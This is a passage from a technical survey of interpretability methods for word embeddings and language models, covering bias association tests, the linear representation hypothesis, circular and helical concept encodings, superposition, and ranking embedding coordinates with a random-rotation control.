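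s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

When all vectors have length 1, s(w) is the dot product of w with the difference between the means of A and B. If A contains only "he" and B only "she", s(w) equals Bolukbasi and colleagues' score.

The effect size, d, measures how cleanly the two target sets separate, not how large their associations are. Suppose two mathematical words have associations of 0.06 and 0.04, and two literary words have −0.03 and −0.05. The difference between the averages is 0.09, the standard deviation of all four associations is 0.053, and d is 1.69. If all four associations were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.69. A report should therefore include the average associations too.

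To test significance, the analyst divides the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds the observed one. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 divisions. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that a significant result can confirm a bias, but a non-significant one can't rule it out. Whitening the embeddings can also change the result, as the previous section described. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

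Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They computed offsets for ten pairs such as she–he and took the first principal component g of these offsets. They then removed the component along g from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition, using the same projection as one round of INLP, and moved the vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she" so that each neutral word was equally close to both. By their measure, this removes the bias completely.

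Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained in the altered vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, then clustered the altered vectors for these words into two groups without using labels. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the change. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9 percent, down from 98.3 percent before the change.

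Removing g changed so little because it lowers the dot product of two word vectors v and w by (v · g)(w · g). If both components along g are 0.2, the dot product falls by only 0.04. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The clustering algorithm, k-means, separates two groups with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could also have reached 92.5 percent on those 1,000 words. Methods such as LEACE prevent this by removing all the information a linear probe could use to predict a label, but they need that label for every word.

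Gonen and Goldberg also found bias in the altered vectors using association tests. They used first names instead of words like "he" because the method had dealt with those words explicitly. The p-value for the association of male and female names with mathematics and the arts was 0.00016, or 2 of the 12,870 divisions. For science and the arts, it was 0.047.

The 92.5 percent figure overstates how much prejudice was left, because some of the words with the strongest female bias, such as "breastfeeding" and "bra", have a factual connection with women. The remaining associations are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the altered vectors to screen job applications, since a classifier could learn from them even if it never saw the words "he" and "she".

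### Counterfactual pairs in large language models

Park, Choe and Veitch applied the same idea to large language models. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which differ only in that concept. "King" and "queen" are such a pair for gender, and "king" and "roi" for English and French. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that the theory predicts that pairs for the same concept have roughly parallel offsets, and that the directions for two causally separable concepts are roughly at right angles. Concepts are causally separable if one can change without affecting the other. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

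The second prediction needs a definition of "right angles". A model computes the score of a next token as the dot product of its final hidden state h with the token's vector u, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

If a change in the context makes French more likely but doesn't affect the odds between masculine and feminine words, the resulting change in h must have a dot product of zero with u_queen − u_king. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves a theorem of this kind for a simplified model of language. This form of orthogonality doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

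Comparing two token offsets with each other, such as u_queen − u_king and u_roi − u_king, is different. The model's predictions leave the angle between them open, so the analyst has to choose an inner product. A causal inner product is one that gives zero for every pair of separable concepts, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains. Park and colleagues' practical version is

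⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This equals the ordinary dot product after whitening. Choosing the inner product to make particular concepts orthogonal would have made the prediction circular, but Σ comes from the whole vocabulary, so the prediction could in principle fail. In Llama-2 7B, Lee and colleagues report, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, translation, plurals and capitals, though not for the relation between a part and its whole. The directions for separable concepts were close to orthogonal.

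That second finding is weak evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions would have produced it. Llama-2 7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016. Whitening weakens the evidence further, because it shrinks the cosines between unrelated vectors towards this random baseline. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Golechha and others in which whitening made random vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability.

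A badly chosen control can hide the problem. In later work on categories, Park and colleagues reported that v_mammal − v_animal is nearly orthogonal to v_animal, and contrasted this with a control that replaces v_animal with a random vector r. But r has a dot product of about zero with v_mammal, so (v_mammal − r) · r is about −|r|². If v_mammal and r have equal length, the cosine between v_mammal − r and r is about −0.71, whatever the model represents. Lee and colleagues conclude that the contrast arises mostly because r is not zero.

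Parallel offsets are much less likely to arise by chance than nearly orthogonal ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, which is zero. It could still arise because the first words of the pairs form one cluster and the second words form another, so the analyst should compare the true pairs with shuffled ones, as Fournier and colleagues did for word vectors. Orthogonality can be tested by comparison with concepts that are not separable. If their directions are also nearly orthogonal under the same inner product, the result is not evidence of separability.

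An intervention gives a more direct test. The analyst adds the language direction to h and measures how this changes the odds of French versus English words and of feminine versus masculine words. Adding a random vector of the same length should barely change either. A large change in the language odds with little change in the gender odds would support the theory.

Even a successful test would cover only part of what people want to know about a language model. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory applies to the last layer, just before the model computes its token scores, and doesn't justify claims about earlier layers. The theory also requires suitable word pairs, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* gives truthfulness as an example of a concept that doesn't correspond to any particular pair of tokens.

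## Concepts that do not lie along one direction

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" covers claims of very different strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised the idea that networks represent properties of their input as directions. According to Lee and colleagues, Smith distinguished two forms of this idea in a 2024 essay. The strong form holds that every concept a network uses is a direction, and the weak form holds that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, but defenders of the weak form can always reply that the failed concept wasn't one of the "some", so nothing can refute it.

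The causal form is Park, Choe and Veitch's theory from the previous section. It requires that a concept's offsets lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it without affecting causally separable concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* writes the last condition as

P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h)

where h is the hidden state, v the concept's direction, and z any causally separable concept.

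Every claim that a concept is linearly represented must be made for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Lee and colleagues make the weak form testable by adding a loss and a tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented in that setting if some W and b keep the average loss of Wh + b at or below ε. The label may be a vector, so a concept can pass even if reading it takes several directions, and whether days of the week count as a counterexample depends on allowing such labels. Passing doesn't prove that training put the concept there, since random features can also allow linear readout.

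### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found planes in the hidden states of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B where the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. The months also form a circle. The researchers found these planes by clustering the features of sparse autoencoders, which re-express hidden states on a larger set of axes.

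In an idealised version, day k is at (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)), so Monday, day 0, is at (1, 0). The difference in means between Monday and the other days then points along the first axis. The table gives each day's score along that direction and the day number predicted by the best linear regression.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" score | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
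| Day number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Predicted number | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the Monday probe is always right, but it gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. The regression explains only 66 percent of the variance and places Monday after Tuesday, because the end of the week can't be next to its start on a straight line.

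Two directions solve the problem. The two coordinates together give an angle, the angle gives the day, and moving two days ahead is a rotation of 103 degrees. Engels and colleagues fitted such a probe by minimising

Σ |PWh − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))|²

where W projects the hidden state onto its first five principal components and P has two rows. Each row is an ordinary linear regression. By Lee and colleagues' definition, then, the weekday can be linearly represented if its label is a point on a circle, even though no single direction captures the cycle. Yao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a family whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. Here, the plane and the order of the days around it survive any invertible linear map, but the equal spacing survives only rotation and uniform scaling.

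A plane could also hold two separate concepts, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. Among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features, the circles for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score based on these conditions. Few of the other high-ranking clusters were interpretable, so it's unclear how common such features are.

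To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent task for months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then changed the day's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole hidden state from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

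### A continuous ring or seven separate states?

If the circle is a continuous scale, points between two days should have meanings such as "late on Monday". Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. The words "very late" moved a day's hidden state slightly towards the next day, and "very early" moved it slightly towards the previous one.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved a day's representation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases like "notably dusty" moved it about as far. When the researchers gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and steered the day halfway towards its neighbour, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steering the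 same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early, changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that are uncertain between two days don't produce hidden states in the gap between them either. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state stayed close to one day's angle and moved towards the centre. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, which may explain why an earlier study found a continuous ring.

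The weekday circle therefore seems to consist of seven overlapping directions in one plane, which departs less from the strong hypothesis than a continuous circle would. However, weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both an order and repeating digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the hidden state for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

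a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this is an ordinary helix, which rises steadily as it turns. The circle with period 10 puts 19 and 29 at the same point because they share a last digit, but the linear term separates them.

They tested the fit on sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a prompt with the wrong first number, they replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted state for the right one and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The table shows the rise at the best layer of GPT-J, alongside results for multiplication.

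| Replacement | a + b | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual hidden state | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the linear term | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix preserves more of what the model uses than nine principal components do, even though principal components capture the most variance. It does worse for multiplication, so the hidden states must contain other useful information about numbers. As with weekdays, a linear probe can target each of the nine functions, so the helix is a counterexample only to the claim that a number's value lies along one line.

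### Positions stored by size

Some small recurrent networks learn a code that is even less linear. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single hidden state.

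The smallest networks used the same directions for every position and marked the position by magnitude. Their hidden state is approximately

h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + s_L e_L

where e_j is the vector for the token at position j and the scales s_j shrink along the sequence. The decimal number 3.52 stores three digits in one coordinate in the same way. No linear function of 3.52 returns its middle digit for every such number, but a reader can take off the 3 and then read the 5. The GRU does something similar by producing the largest token, receiving it back as input and removing it from the state.

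Csordás and colleagues tested two descriptions of the code by using each to replace one or more tokens in the hidden state. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Shared directions, different scales | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

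The second method also works on large networks, so its success alone doesn't identify the code. The first method's failure on small networks is more informative. An intermediate hypothesis, with subspaces for pairs of adjacent tokens, worked at size 256 but also failed at 48 and 64. The small-network results are a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis, though they come from an artificial task. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes but did not test this.

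### Relations that become linear with frequency

Some relations are linear in a model and others are not. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They approximated the model's path from the subject's hidden state s to the object's hidden state o by

o ≈ Ws + b

with one W and b per relation, estimated from eight examples. The offsets in word analogies are the special case where W leaves s unchanged. To test a relation, they used the map to edit the subject's hidden state and counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended object.

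This success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. It was consistently above 90 percent once a relation's average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, this held whether a relation reached that count early or late in training. The relation between a country and its largest city had one of the highest success rates, and the relation between a star and its constellation had one of the lowest.

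The evidence is a correlation across about two dozen factual relations. Nobody changed the training text to test whether more co-occurrences make a relation linear. Still, finding a direction for a common relation is weak evidence that a rare relation has one, even in the same model and layer.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. They trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, and their directions pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

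If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the dot product is 1 with its own direction, 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A threshold above 0.31 removes the false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature 2 between them gets the highest reading, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Superposition works when few features are active at once.

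High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly orthogonal directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two questions about such a space. A set of features is linearly represented if the hidden state is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, h = Σ zᵢaᵢ. It is linearly accessible if each strength zᵢ can also be read with a linear probe, so that bᵢ · h ≈ zᵢ. For m features with at most k active at once, the required number of dimensions grows as follows:

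- k log(m/k) is enough if the decoder may be non-linear.
- Linear probes need at least (k² / log k) log(m/k), and k² log m is enough.

These formulas omit constant factors. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set the constants to 1 in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* and calculate that a million concepts with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions for non-linear decoding and 20,000 for linear probes. A common hidden-state size, 4,096, lies between the two. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a threshold or similar non-linear step to each probe hardly helps.

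The linear bound applies to reading every feature in every allowed combination, so a probe for one concept can still do well in a space that holds many concepts. Suppose a million concepts have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 are active with strength 1. The interference in each probe's reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly detect an inactive concept only about 0.07 percent of the time, but a million probes would produce about 700 false detections alongside the 100 active concepts.

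Garg and colleagues also show why a concept's probe can point in a different direction from the concept's representation. A probe only has to be nearly orthogonal to the vectors that represent *other* concepts. Suppose (1, 0) represents "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) represents "happy". The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read them perfectly. The cosine is 0.6 between the representations but −0.6 between the probes, so judging the concepts' similarity from probe weights would give the wrong sign.

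### New combinations of concepts

In the pentagon example, the readings failed when two features appeared together. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure with synthetic data. They mixed many known concepts into fewer dimensions and trained linear probes to detect whether one concept was above a threshold. They left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data, then tested the probes on those combinations. If concept 1 always appears with concept 2 during training, a probe can succeed by partly tracking concept 2, and then fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3.

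They compared the probes with sparse coding, which looks for the few concepts that best explain each hidden state by minimising

½|h − Az|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

over the strengths z, where the columns of A are the concepts' directions. With the true A, a classifier on the resulting strengths was right about 97 percent of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When the method had to learn A from data, it reached 92 percent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe, but fell behind the probe at larger sizes. Sparse autoencoders, which compute the strengths in a single pass, had no consistent advantage over probing the hidden states directly. Their learned directions were badly wrong, and running the full optimisation with those directions did not fix the problem.

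There is much less evidence from real language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent, linear probes 95.6 and sparse autoencoders 94.6. None of these datasets leaves combinations of concepts out of training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does. An analyst can build a small one, for instance by leaving negative restaurant reviews out of a sentiment probe's training data and testing the probe on them.

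### Words bound to roles

Adding up concepts also fails to capture word order. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so a sum with one vector per word is the same for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model sentence embeddings with tensor products, which bind each word (the filler) to its role in the sentence. If f is the vector for a word and r the vector for its role, the sentence becomes the matrix

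M = Σ f rᵀ

If we leave out the verb and set actor = (1, 0), chef = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the matrix M is [1, 0; 0, 1] for the first sentence and [0, 1; 1, 0] for the second. Multiplying M by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the other roles gives the subject's word vector.

Zhang and McCoy assumed that a model's embedding is a linear function of M. They fitted the word vectors, role vectors and linear map to sentences of the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*". The fit explained over 90 percent of the variance for three embedding models and over 60 percent for three language models' hidden states at the full stop.

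Because finding a word in a given role is a linear operation, they could then calculate the weights of a probe for the subject, verb or object directly. The calculation undoes the fitted linear map, multiplies by u and compares the result with each word vector. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones. They need no training, but the method still needs labels, because fitting the encoder used every word and its role.

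A good fit on such simple sentences is also weaker evidence for role binding than it seems. The sentences used 77 occupations and 5 verbs. In the related intervention experiments, word vectors had 128 numbers and role vectors had 4, which was enough for the encoder to give every word in every role its own unrelated vector. An exploratory test provides stronger evidence, because the encoder also worked for word-role pairs left out of its training data. It can do that only if a word's representation as subject has something in common with its representation as object.

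### How non-linear structure shows

A probe can be highly accurate even when the concept does not lie along one direction, as with the perfect "Monday" probe. For a numerical label, it helps to plot the average error against the true value. The weekday regression puts Monday two days too late and Sunday two days too early, and more texts would not remove that pattern. Such systematic errors suggest a curve or a cycle, and the analyst can refit the probe with sines and cosines as labels.

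Another sign that a concept doesn't lie along one direction is that a small neural network beats the linear probe on held-out data, and still does after checks with control tasks and the kind of relabelling that closed the gap for Othello. But the lack of such a lead doesn't show that the concept is encoded linearly. In GRUs with 64 coordinates, a linear probe and a small neural network both failed to decode the sequence, although the GRUs could repeat it. Only probes that removed the tokens one at a time succeeded.

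An analyst can reveal the shape by averaging the embeddings for each value of the concept and plotting the averages along their leading principal components. Components beyond the first two are worth plotting, since the GPT-2 circles appeared most clearly in the second and third. The order of the averages is also a useful check. The seven day averages can be joined in a loop in 360 ways, and in each of Gupta and colleagues' fits the shortest loop followed the calendar.

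Averages can hide how much individual texts vary. In web text, the hidden states for a given day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average hidden state of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared, so most of the variation came from context that shifted all the days together.

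A smooth curve drawn through class means is the analyst's interpolation, and a flexible curve will fit many arrangements of those means. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for this by fitting their helix to numbers in a random order. Inserting this shuffled fit into the model did not restore its answers.

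## Ranking the individual coordinates of an embedding

An analyst can rank the 768 coordinates of a BERT embedding by how much they matter for a concept such as tense or negation, instead of looking for a direction. The top few coordinates can be enough to predict a concept even when it is spread over all 768, so accurate prediction from those few doesn't show that the model stores the concept only there.

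### Ways to score a coordinate

The quickest method scores coordinate i by |μ⁺ᵢ − μ⁻ᵢ|, where μ⁺ᵢ and μ⁻ᵢ are its averages in the two classes. This is the absolute value of entry i in the difference in means. For attributes with more than two values, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) adds up the gaps between the averages for every pair of values. A coordinate can have a large gap just because all its values are large, so dividing the gap by the coordinate's standard deviation often makes sense.

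To compute mutual information, the analyst sorts a coordinate's values into bins and measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label. This can detect differences that averages miss, for example when one class has very high and very low values and the other has values in between. Like the difference between averages, mutual information scores each coordinate separately, so it misses coordinates that help only in combination with others.

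Probe weights reflect combinations of coordinates. The analyst fits a linear probe to the whole embedding and ranks the coordinates by the absolute size of their weights. One variant, recursive elimination, drops the coordinates with the smallest weights, refits the probe and repeats. Another variant uses an L1 penalty and keeps the coordinates with non-zero weights.

Greedy selection starts with the coordinate that gives the best probe on its own, then keeps adding whichever coordinate improves the probe most. Testing every combination is impractical, since 768 coordinates have about 8 × 10²⁵ subsets of size 12. Even the greedy method needs about 37,000 probes to choose 50 coordinates. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) avoids training a new probe for each subset by fitting a normal distribution to the embeddings of each class.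 Deleting the other coordinates' entries from the mean and covariance matrix gives the distribution for any subset, without refitting.

They applied the method to grammatical attributes such as tense and case in 36 languages. On average, about 35 coordinates were enough for BERT and about 10 for fastText. Real embeddings are not quite normally distributed, so the estimated information sometimes fell when they added a coordinate, which can't happen to true mutual information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) describes a later selection method that generally did better than ranking by probe weights.

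An analyst can also remove one coordinate at a time and measure how much performance on a task changes. This measures what each coordinate contributes beyond the others, so if two coordinates hold the same information, removing either one changes little and both look unimportant.

### Large weights on coordinates that hold only noise

Probe weights have a problem of their own, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained to brain researchers. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal s together with the heartbeat d, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

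x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The second sensor contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat. From the two non-zero weights alone, we can conclude only that at least one of the sensors contains the signal.

The noise coordinate can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the second of two coordinates has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. The film reviews in the section on fitting probes had the same structure, with review length as the noise.

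Ranking coordinates by weight can also miss one that contains the signal. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ with extra noise, the best probe gives x₂ a weight of zero.

Haufe and colleagues correct the weights with the covariance matrix of the data. For a probe with output ŝ = w · x, the corrected vector, which they call the activation pattern, is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the embeddings, both classes together. For a probe with several outputs, the formula becomes A = ΣₓWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Entry i of a is the covariance between coordinate i and the probe's output, divided by the output's variance. In the heartbeat example, let s have variance 1 and d variance 4, and let them be independent. Then Σₓ = [5, 4; 4, 4], and

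Σₓw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

so the correction assigns the signal to the first sensor alone.

A least-squares probe has the weights Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y), where x is the embedding, y is the label and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of x. Multiplying the weights by Σₓ gives the pattern Cov(x, y), which for two classes is proportional to the difference in means. The corrected ranking for a two-class probe therefore orders the coordinates by the gap between their class means. This ranking still depends on the axes, because rotating the embeddings also rotates the pattern and changes which coordinates rank highest.

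### How far a short list gets without any special coordinates

A simple model shows what to expect when no coordinate is special. Take two equally common classes of embeddings with 768 coordinates. The noise is independent, normally distributed and has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The class averages lie on either side of a midpoint, each at distance δ from it along a direction u. If a probe sees only a subset S of the coordinates, its best possible accuracy is

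Φ(δ√f), where f = Σ uᵢ² over the coordinates in S

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and f is the share of the direction's squared length that comes from the chosen coordinates.

Let δ be 2. A probe on the whole embedding is then right Φ(2) = 97.7 percent of the time. If all 768 coordinates have an equal share of the direction, f is 1/768 for a single coordinate, and its accuracy is Φ(0.072) = 52.9 percent, barely better than chance. Yet the analyst can discard any 384 coordinates and still reach Φ(1.41) = 92.1 percent.

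In practice the shares are not even. A direction drawn at random has some large entries and many small ones, purely by chance, and a ranking finds the large ones. To estimate what the k largest of d coordinates hold, find the t for which a standard normal variable lies outside ±t with probability k/d. Then

f ≈ k/d + 2tφ(t)

where φ is the normal density. For the 12 largest of 768, t is 2.42 and f is 0.119, so 1.6 percent of the coordinates hold 12 percent of the squared length. If the classes are further apart, with δ = 4.76, these 12 coordinates give an accuracy of Φ(1.645), or 95 percent.

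| Coordinates the probe sees | Share of squared length | Accuracy, δ = 2 | Accuracy, δ = 4.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 100% | 97.7% | over 99.99% |
| Random 384 | 50% | 92.1% | 99.96% |
| 25 largest | 20.6% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| 12 largest | 11.9% | 75.5% | 95.0% |
| Random 25 | 3.3% | 64.1% | 80.5% |
| 100 smallest | 0.1% | 52.7% | 56.5% |

The number of coordinates needed to match a full probe depends heavily on how far apart the classes are, so a short list of sufficient coordinates is not evidence that a concept is localised. Reaching 95 percent of the full probe's accuracy takes 12 coordinates at a separation of δ = 4.76 and a little over 100 at δ = 2, although the direction is equally spread out in both cases. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information in fewer coordinates than BERT, but with 50 coordinates fastText also encoded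 most attributes better. Better class separation in fastText could explain part of the difference in list length.

### The random-rotation control

Real embeddings don't have independent, equal noise in every coordinate, so the table can't serve as a baseline for a real study. The analyst can get one by rotating the actual embeddings at random and repeating the analysis. As "Which measurements survive a change of axes" explains, a rotation preserves everything an L2-penalised probe can read, but it destroys any special role of the original axes. The procedure is:

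1. Choose a measure of concentration in advance, such as the accuracy of the top 12 coordinates or the number needed to reach 95 percent of the full probe's accuracy.
2. Do any centring or rescaling of the embeddings once. Then rank the coordinates on the training texts and compute the measure on the test texts.
3. Fill a d × d matrix with independent standard normal numbers and make its columns orthonormal with the Gram–Schmidt process. The result, Q, is a random rotation.
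4. Replace every embedding h, in both training and test texts, with Qh.
5. Check that an L2-penalised probe on all the coordinates performs as before. If it doesn't, there is a mistake or a step that rescales single coordinates.
6. Rank the coordinates again from scratch, select the top ones, refit the probe and compute the measure.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with, say, 99 rotations. If the original axes give a shorter list than all of them, the p-value is 1/100.

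If the original result falls within the range of the rotated ones, the short list provides no evidence about the model's axes. If the original list is clearly shorter, the axes matter in some way, but the top coordinates may still not represent the concept. A few coordinates with very high variance can also cause the difference, because rotation spreads their noise over all the coordinates and makes the rotated ones worse predictors. Repeating the control without the high-variance coordinates would test this explanation.

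The control comes from image recognition. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether it is meaningful that single units in a network respond to lamps or bicycle wheels. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions, any set of axes would produce such units. They counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in a layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and then rotated the layer at random. The count fell by 80 percent, though the rotated layer could support exactly the same classifications. Partial rotations lowered the count gradually. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a similar drop in an ordinary ResNet-50, but none in modified versions whose layer had no activation function. "When single coordinates do carry meaning" discusses why the results differ.

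A comparison with random subsets of coordinates is more common, but it doesn't test whether the axes are special. Wang and colleagues used an L1 penalty to select coordinates for grammaticality from all of a model's layers, then compared them with 30 random subsets of the same size. About ten selected coordinates were enough for a good probe. Random subsets also worked to some extent, which shows that information about grammaticality is widespread. The selected coordinates had a larger advantage when the subsets were smaller, but any ranking should produce an advantage. In the simple model with δ = 4.76, which has no special axes, the 12 largest coordinates reach 95 percent and 12 random ones about 72 percent.

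Probing the lower-ranked coordinates also shows how widely information is spread. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama 2 7B by importance for a language task and trained probes on successive groups of 64. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the least important groups beat the random baseline.

### Short lists for nine linguistic properties

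Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, used sentence pairs that differ in one property. For negation, a pair might be "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". A language model wrote 1,000 pairs for each of nine properties, plus 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences. They averaged the final hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet over all the tokens in a sentence and gave each of the 768 coordinates a score:

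0.6 × Wilcoxon + 0.2 × mutual information + 0.2 × probe weight

The Wilcoxon term is the negative logarithm of a p-value and measures how consistently a coordinate shifts in the same direction from the first sentence of a pair to the second. The last term uses weights taken after recursive elimination has reduced the embedding to 20 coordinates. All three terms are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

They then added coordinates in order of score until a logistic probe trained on them reached 95 percent of the accuracy of a probe on the whole embedding. The table shows how many coordinates this took.

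| Property | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality ("is red", "could be red") | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Polarity ("passed", "failed") | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Quantity ("two", "several") | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier ("easy", "surprisingly easy") | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness ("the", "a") | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Active or passive voice | 30 | 1 | 263 |
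| Synonym | 392 | 26 | 7 |

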